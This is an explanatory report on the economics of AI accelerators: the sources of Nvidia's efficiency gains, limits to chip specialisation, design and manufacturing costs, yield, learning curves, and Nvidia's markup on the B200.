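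|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction (64 multiply-adds) | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 16% |

Tensor cores carry out the matrix instructions. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each first-generation core could do 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. Later generations handle larger matrices. As in the TPU, one instruction sets off a lot of arithmetic on numbers that are already in place. But Nvidia put many small matrix units inside programmable processors, while Google built its first TPU around a single large array.

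Lower energy per operation allows higher speed because a chip's power is limited. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At the energies per operation in the table, that power would support about 44 trillion operations per second with single multiply-adds and about 640 trillion with 16-bit matrix instructions. The H100's real speeds are higher because it uses a newer manufacturing process, but the ratio of 14 is a fair estimate of the speed gained from larger instructions.

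### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

To measure the combined effect of these improvements over a decade, Nvidia's Dally compared the K20X, a GPU from 2012 with a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which reaches about 4,000 trillion, or 1,015 times as many. Nvidia calls the trend "Huang's law" after Jensen Huang, and Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name.

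In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) extended the comparison to Blackwell and reported a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X's generation to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Larger instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | – | 2× |
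| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The factors for the H100 multiply to exactly 1,000 because Dally gave no figure for larger instructions in the lecture, and the 13 is calculated from the total. Formats and larger instructions together account for a factor of 200 in the first column, and the manufacturing process for only 2.5. Dally measured about a threefold improvement in performance per watt between the "28-nanometre" and "4-nanometre" processes, although their names suggest a sevenfold gain.

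The split between formats and instructions is less certain than the total gain. Dally attributes a fourfold gain to each halving of the format, from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8, because a multiplication then takes a quarter of the energy. But the H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If that halving counts as a twofold gain, formats contributed a factor of 8 and the larger instructions must have contributed a factor of 25.

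Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it mixes number formats. A calculation with 4-bit numbers can't do everything a 16-bit calculation can, and the formats can't keep shrinking at this rate. They find that mixing formats over a narrow selection of recent chips nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

The speedup from the K20X to the H100 depends heavily on which kinds of arithmetic are compared. The thousandfold figure compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100, and counts the multiplications that the H100 skips through sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the H100 is 251 times as fast as the K20X was at 32 bits. With both chips doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it is 17 times as fast, or about 33% faster each year. These figures measure speed per chip, and prices per chip rose over the same period.

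### Which gains can be repeated

**Number formats.** A 4-bit number format can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, the remaining gain would be fourfold, or about four years of progress at the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for price-performance. Loss of accuracy may prevent further halving before then, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

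Engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number effectively takes up 4.5 bits. Software also cuts off rare extreme values, which leaves more of the 16 available values for the range where most numbers lie. Dally says that cutting off the extremes in the best place makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Still, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that models lose quality at 4 bits compared with 8.

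Dally expects future formats to go well below 4 bits, and points out that coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Such coding would mainly save memory and data movement, though, because a multiplier still has to work on the decoded numbers. He concedes that the next step will be harder than the move from 32 to 16 bits.

Larger instructions have cut instruction overhead in current Nvidia GPUs to about 11%, according to Dally's 2026 lecture. Removing the rest would improve efficiency by little more than a tenth, so a chip wired for a single model, with no instructions at all, could gain no more than that by eliminating the overhead.

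**Sparsity.** Neural networks often work with most of their connections removed, but the remaining weights lie in irregular positions, and Dally spent years on designs that failed to exploit this sparsity efficiently. Nvidia solved the hardware problem by requiring a regular pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This restricts which weights developers can keep. They have to set small weights to zero and then retrain the model to make up for the loss. A stricter pattern with only one non-zero weight in four could double the peak speed again.

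A Blackwell GPU consists of two chips, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. The second chip doubles the GPU's speed but also adds to its cost, so it does little to improve operations per dollar. Dally acknowledged that the 5,000-fold gain is 2,500-fold per chip.

In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and reading, writing and moving data used nearly all of the rest. Eliminating the energy used on data, which is impossible, would therefore roughly double the chip's efficiency.

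Manufacturing contributed a gain of 2.5 times in a decade, or about 10% a year. It is the only item in Dally's breakdown that resembles a steady trend, and he expects it to weaken.

If the next decade brings one more halving of the number format, another doubling from sparsity, the end of instruction overhead and another factor of 2.5 from manufacturing, the combined gain would be about 11-fold, or 27% a year, compared with 1,000-fold in the decade to the H100. This is only an illustration, because it leaves out savings in data movement and future inventions. Dally still sees room for "a bunch of doublings", but they would have to come largely from new inventions. A forecast that extends the old trend therefore assumes that engineers will make those inventions fast enough to sustain it.

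Past gains from number formats, instructions and sparsity came from design work, so higher spending can bring similar gains sooner only if some of it funds the design of chips and formats.

### Bitcoin chips and the accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, looked at the limits of specialisation in several industries. They wanted to separate the gains due to better design from those due to better transistors, and defined:

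chip specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties

A model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates the gain expected from a chip's transistors, based on its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and the model predicts a tenfold gain from its transistors, the specialisation return has not improved.

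The fixed function in Bitcoin mining is a scrambling procedure called SHA-256. Over about four years of ASIC development, the number of SHA-256 calculations per second per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. In the last two years of the data, the designs didn't improve at all.

The large gain from specialisation had come earlier, when miners gave up general-purpose chips. Across all their data, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the best ASIC was about 600 times as good as the first and about 600,000 times as good as a CPU, so the first ASIC was already about 1,000 times as good as the CPU. After that, designers had little left to improve because the chip's function was fixed and simple, according to the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects.

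However, Bitcoin chips had unusual room to gain from better transistors because their designers started with cheap, outdated manufacturing processes. They then caught up, moving from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months. Leading AI chips already use some of the best processes available, so their makers can't repeat that jump.

Other mature uses showed a similar pattern. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast, but the fastest designs used their transistors no better than the oldest one. Over six years, GPUs became four to six times as fast at running computer games, with a specialisation return between 0.95 and 1.44.

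Neural networks were a partial exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied image-recognition networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. Performance rose by a factor of up to 24, and better design contributed a factor of up to 6. They expected the gain from design to level off as the field matured, and it had already done so in the fastest designs.

Dally credits the manufacturing process with a factor of only 2.5 out of 1,000, which seems to contradict these findings. Much of the disagreement arises because Dally measures the process by performance per watt, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff also count the extra transistors that fit on a newer chip. When they simulated accelerators for 16 tasks, most of the speedup came from using more transistors to do more work in parallel. A tensor core needs the energy that larger instructions save, but it also needs room on the chip,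 which denser transistors provide. Dally's figures therefore understate how much a lack of better transistors would slow AI chips down.

However, AI chips have gained from smaller number formats, which Bitcoin chips could not. A miner's calculation has to be exact to the last bit, whereas a neural network tolerates rounding, so AI designers could use numbers with fewer bits. Of the gains from specialisation, this one has the clearest limit, so AI may still follow, at a later date, Bitcoin's pattern of one large jump and then slower progress.

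### TPUs and GPUs in 2026

The newest chips give some support to this view. If specialisation had kept improving performance, Google's more specialised design should have pulled further ahead of Nvidia's since 2015. The first TPU outperformed Nvidia's K80 by a factor of 13 to 15. Ibarra and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, compared Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and B300, running the same language model at 8 bits. At the setting that suited Ironwood best, it produced about 5% more text per second than either GPU, and at most other settings the GPUs were faster.

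GPUs caught up by adopting matrix units and 8-bit arithmetic, the main features that had set the TPU apart. Ironwood often produces text more cheaply because it costs less per hour. Nvidia still leads in 4-bit arithmetic because Ironwood has no hardware for it. Google has added that hardware to the next version, the TPUv8i, which Ibarra and colleagues expect to compete with Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. The two companies are converging on the same features, and adopting each one gives a one-time gain in performance.

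Specialising further would also increase the risk that a chip no longer suits the models people want to run. Google's engineers found that all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images and made up about 5% of Google's own work. The first TPU could serve the other 95% because it accelerated matrix multiplication, which all of the networks relied on.

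Language models have kept changing since. DeepSeek V3 uses a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to each other. A chip with the older form wired into it could not have used the new one. DeepSeek V3 is also a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. According to Ibarra and colleagues, this produces groups of uneven size, which programmers have to rearrange before a TPU's matrix units can process them efficiently.

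Even a programmable chip has a fixed ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses for each new piece of text, and it uses each weight only once per read. The memory is constantly busy while most of the multipliers are idle, much as in the first TPU. This imbalance has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed and size of the memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as often as 16-bit arithmetic speed. For work limited by memory, a new chip therefore brings a smaller gain than its peak arithmetic speed suggests.

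## How production volume lowers the cost of a chip

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the factory then makes ten thousand copies or a million, so larger orders spread that upfront cost over more chips and lower the cost of each one. Manufacturing each chip also gets cheaper with volume, because engineers learn to waste less silicon and big plants produce more per dollar than small ones. If these savings are still large at the volumes AI companies buy today, extra spending makes computation cheaper and η, the spending elasticity of price, is negative.

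### Spreading the design cost

Let F be the fixed design cost. It covers engineers' pay, design tools, the software a chip needs, and the masks, which are the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Let N be the number of chips made from the design and c the cost of making one more. Then:

unit cost = F/N + c

Published estimates of F for advanced chips run from about $50 million to $1 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave an estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's first chip. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* reports that experts told Reuters one version of such a chip could cost that much, and that software and supporting hardware could double the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the consultancy International Business Strategies estimates $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre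 process, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design before manufacture).

The IBS figures are probably too high for most projects. The $725 million applies to a company with no earlier designs to reuse, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. In 2018 IBS put the cost of a 5-nanometre chip at $542 million, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What will that chip cost?* argues that only two or three such chips would be in production if they cost that much. SemiAnalysis worked with startups that created 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software. A frontier accelerator is a bigger project than a startup's first chip, so it could plausibly cost $500 million, but nobody outside the companies knows the figure well.

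The table below uses F = $500 million. The manufacturing cost, c = $5,000, is only an illustration.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Unit cost | Saving per chip if volume doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | 45% |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $5,500 | 5% |

The same formula gives a value for η. If buyers pay exactly the unit cost, total spending on the chip is F + cN, and the elasticity works out as

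η = −F ÷ (cN)

This is −1 at 100,000 chips, −0.1 at a million and −0.01 at ten million. So the design cost can make η strongly negative for a small producer but has little effect on it for a very large one.

Nvidia sells so many chips that design cost matters little. Even if the H100's generation cost $1 billion to design, spreading that over the four million chips sold would add only $250 to each, or about 1% of the price.

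The formula also assumes that extra money buys more copies of the same design. If the money goes to a competing design instead, someone pays F again and the number of copies of each design may not rise. The same happens when a company replaces its designs more often. OpenAI reportedly plans a second version of its chip for 2028 and a new one every year after that, so each design will have less time to earn back its cost.

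### When a company's own chip pays for itself

A company that needs N chips can buy them at a price B each, or design its own and pay F + cN. If the two chips do equal work, the costs are the same when

N = F ÷ (B − c)

With B = $30,000 and the figures above, the company breaks even at 20,000 chips. A design cost of $75 million lowers the threshold to 3,000 chips, and $1 billion raises it to 40,000. These are modest numbers for a large AI developer, since the 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP worked out earlier needs about 29,000 H100s by itself. So it is unsurprising that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all design AI chips.

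The condition that both chips do equal work is hard to meet. If the company's chip does a fraction k of the work of the bought one, the threshold becomes F ÷ (kB − c). At k = 0.5, the company needs 50,000 chips. At k = 1/6, buying the same amount of work costs as much as manufacturing the company's own chip, so no volume is enough.

A first attempt can also fail outright. Sending a finished design to the factory, which engineers call taping out, costs tens of millions of dollars and usually takes about six months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to find the fault and tape out again. A second tape-out costs little compared with $500 million, but the delay can make the chip less competitive because chips on the open market keep improving.

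### Competing with chips that keep improving

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) models a buyer's choice between a universal processor, such as a CPU, and a specialised one. The specialised chip is faster, but it costs more because fewer copies share its design cost. Improvement in universal chips is central to the model, because for the price of one specialised chip the buyer could get a series of universal chips, each better than the last.

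Let T be the number of years that series would last. The model compares the total work each option does over those T years. If universal chips improve at a rate λ per year, and r = ln(1 + λ), the specialised chip is the better choice when

speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the universal chips over the T years, as a multiple of their speed at the start. T depends on how much more the specialised chip costs:

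T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

Here m is the number of years a buyer keeps each universal chip, and κ (kappa) is the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind. The division by two is there because, judging by Intel's accounts, a universal chip's share of fixed costs is about equal to its manufacturing cost, for a total of 2κ.

Thompson and Spanuth used m = 4 years, κ = $50 and F = $30 million. The $30 million is for a design on an older manufacturing process; a leading-edge design cost about $80 million in 2018. They took the rate of progress from official US price statistics, in which the performance per dollar of universal chips rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The table gives the number of chips at which specialising starts to pay.

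| Speed-up from specialising | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

For example, with a tenfold speed-up and a production run of 167,000, each specialised chip bears $180 of design cost and $50 of manufacturing cost, or $230 in total, against $100 for a universal chip. The same money therefore buys a series of universal chips that lasts 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 years. If universal chips get 48% faster each year, they are 37 times as fast at the end of the series as at the start. Their average speed over the series is about ten times the starting speed, which matches the specialised chip.

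When universal chips improve more slowly, specialising pays at much lower volumes. Thompson and Spanuth used this to explain why specialised chips spread after progress in CPUs slowed. They also expected the process to reinforce itself. As users move to specialised chips, fewer buyers remain to pay for the next universal chip, so its progress slows further and more users leave. This makes computation cheaper for AI, while programs that have to stay on CPUs fall behind.

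But the thresholds for slow progress are too low, because they hold only if chips stay in use for decades. At 27,000 chips and a tenfold speed-up, the specialised chip costs nearly 12 times as much as the universal one, so T is 46 years. A buyer who replaced both kinds of chip every four years would need the specialised one to do more work per dollar from the start. With the same inputs, that requires a production volume of about 32,000 chips at a tenfold speed-up and 200,000 at a twofold speed-up, whatever the rate of progress.

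Progress also matters because a chip takes years to design. Suppose a company spends two and a half years designing a chip to do the same work as one that sells for $30,000 when the project starts. Epoch AI's figure for the annual gain in price-performance is 49%, very close to the fast case in the table. At that rate, the same work costs about $11,100 on the open market by the time the design is ready, and the break-even volume rises from 20,000 chips to about 82,000. If bought chips improved by only 8% a year, it would rise to about 25,000. Sensible designers aim to beat the chips already on sale, but they have to beat them by much more when progress is fast.

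Faster design work would reduce this penalty. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took their Jalapeño chip from concept to tape-out in nine months, compared with the usual two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI used its own models to help with layout and optimisation. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, describes a smaller saving, about half the typical development time. With a nine-month design period and progress of 49% a year, the break-even volume in the example is about 29,000 chips instead of 82,000.

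AI may also lower F itself. Software and verification make up 65% of the IBS estimate, and both consist largely of writing and checking code. OpenAI has not said what Jalapeño cost, so the size of any saving is unknown.

Moving existing programs to a new chip adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting code costs $11 per line, so a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million to rewrite, and Microsoft Office, with 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. The same cost makes a company that has moved to a new chip slow to go back.

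### Yield

A factory makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, and it spends as much on the faulty chips as on the good ones. The yield is the share of chips that work. Suppose defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and a single defect ruins a chip. A chip with an area of A square centimetres then works with probability

Y = e^(−DA)

This example assumes an accelerator of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest size the equipment can print, and that 65 fit on a wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. A wafer on its 3-nanometre process costs about $20,000, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. The defect rates below are illustrative.

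| Defects per square centimetre | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafer cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 3 | $7,500 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | $1,500 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | $690 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 44 | $460 |

Large chips gain the most from cleaner manufacturing. Cutting the defect rate from 0.4 to 0.05 per square centimetre makes the accelerator's silicon about 16 times cheaper, but it raises the yield of a one-square-centimetre chip only from 67% to 95%. Actual yields for large chips are higher than those calculated with the formula, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Manufacturers rarely disclose the figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from public specifications and analysts' reports.

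Making a chip takes a very long series of steps, any of which can ruin it. An example in the discussion below *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* assumes a 1% chance of a fatal fault each time a wafer passes through a machine. After ten passes, 90% of the chips are still good. After 100 passes, by the same arithmetic, only 37% are. Yield rises with experience because engineers test finished chips, trace the failures to a particular machine or step, and correct it. Large volumes speed this up by exposing rare faults, such as one that spoils one chip in ten thousand and would usually not show up in the first thousand.

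Much of this knowledge applies to the manufacturing process rather than to any single chip. TSMC also makes phone processors and many other products, so an AI chip can benefit from mistakes that engineers have already found and fixed on other companies' chips. Because AI chips are only part of what TSMC makes, doubling the spending on them less than doubles the factory's experience.

The savings from improving yield are also limited. Once the accelerator in the table reaches a yield of 67%, eliminating every remaining defect would lower its silicon cost from $460 to about $310. That is a third of the silicon cost, but only about $150 on a product that costs thousands of dollars to make.

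### The cost of a factory

The cost of building a leading-edge chip factory has risen for decades, a pattern known in the industry as Rock's law. It seems to have risen more slowly than in the usual version of the law, which has the cost doubling about every four years, or growing 19% a year. Thompson and Spanuth found that the cost rose 11% a year over 25 years, and cite an estimate of 13% a year when the cost of developing the manufacturing process is included. At those rates it doubles every six or seven years. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion, which TechSpot reports is $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre one.

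In the discussion below *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, one participant extrapolated the four-year doubling in factory costs and calculated that by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. Another replied that factories' output had risen along with their cost, which kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The second point matters more for the price of computation, because a more expensive factory raises the price of a chip only if its output doesn't rise in proportion.

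A factory running at 50,000 wafers a month processes three million wafers in five years. Spread over those wafers, the IBS figures for construction and equipment come to roughly $9,300 per wafer at 2 nanometres, and $6,700 at 3 nanometres if that factory has the same capacity. The estimated price of a wafer rises by a similar proportion, from $20,000 at 3 nanometres to $30,000 at 2 nanometres. A 2-nanometre wafer must therefore hold more than 1.5 times as many transistors as a 3-nanometre one before the cost per transistor falls.

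People in the industry disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Thompson and Spanuth cite Samsung and others who believed by 2016 that the cost per transistor had started to rise. They also cite Qualcomm's view that the cheapest process might be the 28-nanometre one from 2011. According to SemiAnalysis, the cost was still falling at 5 and even 3 nanometres, but only for customers who order a large volume of wafers. Differences in order size may explain part of the disagreement. A small customer has few chips over which to spread the higher design cost of a new process and may do better on an old one, while a large customer benefits from the new process.

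Volume strongly affects cost until a factory is full. If the 2-nanometre factory processed only 25,000 wafers a month, its construction and equipment would cost $18,700 per wafer instead of $9,300. Once the factory is full, making more chips requires another one, which costs about as much as the first.

A smaller factory would not avoid the problem, because some of the equipment comes only in large, expensive units. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). In 2021 it sold 42 of them for a total of €6.3 billion, an average of €150 million each. A leading factory might have ten. Each machine makes its light by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser. A laser too weak to vaporise the tin would produce no light, so ASML can't sell a half-size machine at half the price. A factory with a fiftieth of the budget would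 therefore make far less than a fiftieth of the chips.

High costs have driven most manufacturers out of the leading edge. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–03 and four in 2014–16, one of which then announced that it would not develop the next process. As companies merged or left, the average market share of those that remained rose from about 4% to 25%, or 14% a year. Together with market growth of 5% a year, this was enough to cover costs that rose 13% a year. But on those trends, the market would have room for only one leading manufacturer at some point between 2026 and 2032, and Thompson and Spanuth concluded that manufacturers would have to slow down before then.

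Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going below 7 nanometres would be worthwhile, but the industry did it anyway. Broadcom started shipping a 2-nanometre computing chip in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). This is probably partly because AI companies now spend enough on chips to justify factories that a market growing at 5% a year could not have supported. If so, the formula F/N + c leaves out an economy of scale, which is that a larger market pays for a new generation of factories that would otherwise be built later or not at all.

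### Learning curves

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of making aeroplanes. The pattern that now bears his name, Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units made so far, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, economists call this a learning rate of 20%, and w is about 0.32. A tenfold increase in cumulative production then cuts the cost by 52%.

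*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways of making a fixed design and left out improvements that come from new designs. Most of the gain in AI chips since 2012 has come from new designs. Later writers have often applied Wright's law to technologies whose designs change, and the law then covers gains from research as well as from manufacturing experience.

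The best-known estimate for chips concerns DRAM, the working memory of computers. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed individual manufacturers quarter by quarter through seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip as from a competitor making one more, and it learned as much from foreign competitors' production as from domestic competitors'.

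In an industry of four equally large companies, each would therefore get half of its learning from its own production and half from the other three combined. So a large order with one manufacturer also lowers costs at the others, though by less.

This evidence is old, but it is quite directly relevant to accelerators, because high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM and, according to Epoch AI, is the most expensive part of an AI chip. The true learning rate may be lower than 20%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, accounts for manufacturers making several products at once and finds smaller learning effects. It also finds that companies learn fastest early in a product's life, so if a chip stays on sale for many years, most of the savings will come near the start.

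### Learning or the passage of time

Wright's law has a rival. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers also use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−at)

A price forecast depends on which law is correct. Wright's law implies that ordering more chips makes them cheaper, while Moore's law implies that the price falls on schedule regardless of how many people buy.

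Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to some year, predicted later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs, repeating this for many starting years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other nearly always did too, and by a similar amount.

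The reason is that production of almost all of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. Suppose that cost depends only on time, as in Moore's law, and that cumulative production happens to grow as x = A × e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A) ÷ g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law with w = a/g. The data fit a learning curve perfectly even though production has no effect on cost. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues confirmed it by calculating a/g for each technology from the two growth rates, and the result closely matched the w they got by fitting Wright's law directly.

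AI chips illustrate the problem. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so g = ln 3.3 ≈ 1.19. Price-performance has grown 49% a year, so a = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40. Then w is about 0.33, and the implied learning rate is 21%, almost exactly what Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. This doesn't show that production volume explains the whole fall in price, because the calculation would give the same 21% if the price had fallen purely with the passage of time.

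The choice of unit makes this match even less informative. Computing capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip. If chips became twice as fast while the number sold and the price per chip stayed the same, production measured in FLOP/s would double and the cost per FLOP/s would halve. The fall in cost would look like a result of production experience even if experience had played no part in it.

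To separate the laws, researchers need cases in which production speeds up or slows down for reasons unrelated to cost. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar power. If its production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law predicts that costs would also fall faster, while Moore's predicts no change. Their data contained too few such cases. They did find some evidence that experience matters in addition to current output. A third law, in which cost depends only on annual production, gave slightly worse short-term forecasts than the laws based on cumulative production or on time. They also tried a formula that combined learning and time. It fitted past data well but predicted badly, as one would expect if the two effects can't be separated in the data.

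The Second World War provided a better test of whether production experience lowers costs, because governments ordered weapons when they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Production also rose and fell too abruptly to follow a smooth trend. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used these conditions to separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time across a large collection of military products. The two contributed in roughly similar proportions to the fall in costs.

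If the same split applied to AI chips, w would be about half of 0.33, or 0.17. To turn this into a spending elasticity, compare two worlds that differ only in that one spends ten times as much on chips every year. The extra experience lowers the price, which lets the same money buy more chips, which adds more experience. Working this through gives

η = −w ÷ (1 − w)

With w = 0.17, η is about −0.2, and ten times the spending lowers the price of computation by roughly 37%. If production volume explained the whole trend, η would be about −0.5 and the price would be 68% lower. These figures are very uncertain, because wartime weapon designs changed much less than AI chip designs do, and the value of 0.33 relies on computing capacity as its unit, which is questionable. A value near −0.2 shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but it suggests that learning could matter to a forecast.

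### Where the savings run out

A company that makes a million chips of one design would save little per chip by spreading the design cost over more chips. In the example with F = $500 million, each chip costs $5,500 at that volume. Making two million would lower this by $250, and no increase in volume would lower it by more than $500, or 9%.

Keeping a design on sale for longer has a similarly small effect. A producer that makes a million chips a year and replaces the design annually pays $500 in design cost per chip. If it kept the same design for five years, it would pay $100, and the total cost per chip would fall by 7%. *Transformative AI and Compute* predicts that hardware will get better first and cheaper later, once designs stabilise, and Cotra's 2020 forecast includes an allowance for such savings. On the figures here, spreading the design cost over more chips could account for only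 a small part of that allowance, and the rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing or lower profits.

The remaining $5,000 pays for wafers, memory and packaging, which a producer must buy for every chip. TSMC and the memory companies already operate on a very large scale, so another large order does little to lower their costs and may raise their prices if they are short of capacity. Wafers also cost more on newer processes. They are about $30,000 each at 2 nanometres and could reach $45,000 on later processes, according to press reports collected in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025). For the accelerator in the yield example, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a rise from $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer adds about $340 to the cost of each working chip, which is more than the $250 the producer would save by doubling its output from one million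 chips to two million.

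## In-house chips and the seller's margin

Larger production runs lower the cost of making a chip, but buyers of a leading Nvidia accelerator pay about five times that cost. Google and Amazon avoid much of the markup by designing their own chips, so published comparisons show those chips giving far more computation per dollar. Avoiding the markup is a one-time saving, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the in-house advantage comes from lower prices and how much from better hardware.

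### From the wafer to the price

The most detailed public cost estimate covers the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates Nvidia's gross margin on the chip at about 80%, meaning that about 80% of the price is left after production costs. With a production cost of $6,400, that implies a price of about $32,000. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

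Epoch AI drew each uncertain cost at random from a plausible range, added up the results and repeated this many times. The table uses the middle of each range instead and assumes that 65 pieces of silicon fit on a wafer, as in the earlier yield example.

| Item | How the cost arises | Cost | Share of a $32,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Two large dies from a $17,000 wafer, 60% of which work | $870 | 3% |
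| Memory | 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory at $15 per GB | $2,880 | 9% |
| Packaging | TSMC's charge for joining dies and memory | $1,100 | 3% |
| Failed packages | 20% fail, and their dies and memory are a total loss | $940 | 3% |
| Other parts | Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $610 | 2% |
| Nvidia's gross profit | | $25,600 | 80% |

The silicon that does the arithmetic makes up about 3% of the price, and memory costs more than three times as much. The costs in the table are what Nvidia pays its suppliers, so they already include the profits of TSMC and the memory makers.

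A saving in production can have a large or a small effect on the price, depending on how the seller sets it. If Nvidia always charges five times its costs, making the silicon $400 cheaper lowers the price by $2,000. If it charges whatever buyers will pay, the price doesn't change and Nvidia keeps the $400. Epoch AI assumes a fixed markup when it estimates that about $1,000 of extra memory in the H200 added about $4,000 to its price, at a margin of 75%.

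Nvidia's overall margin is slightly lower than its margin on the B200. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Part of the difference is probably because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger assemblies, at a lower margin. Margins on single chips have been higher still. In 2024 SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin above 85%.

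Gross margin leaves out research, salaries and other running costs. For Nvidia, these operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the same quarter, or 8% of revenue. After paying them, the company still had 67 cents of every dollar of revenue.

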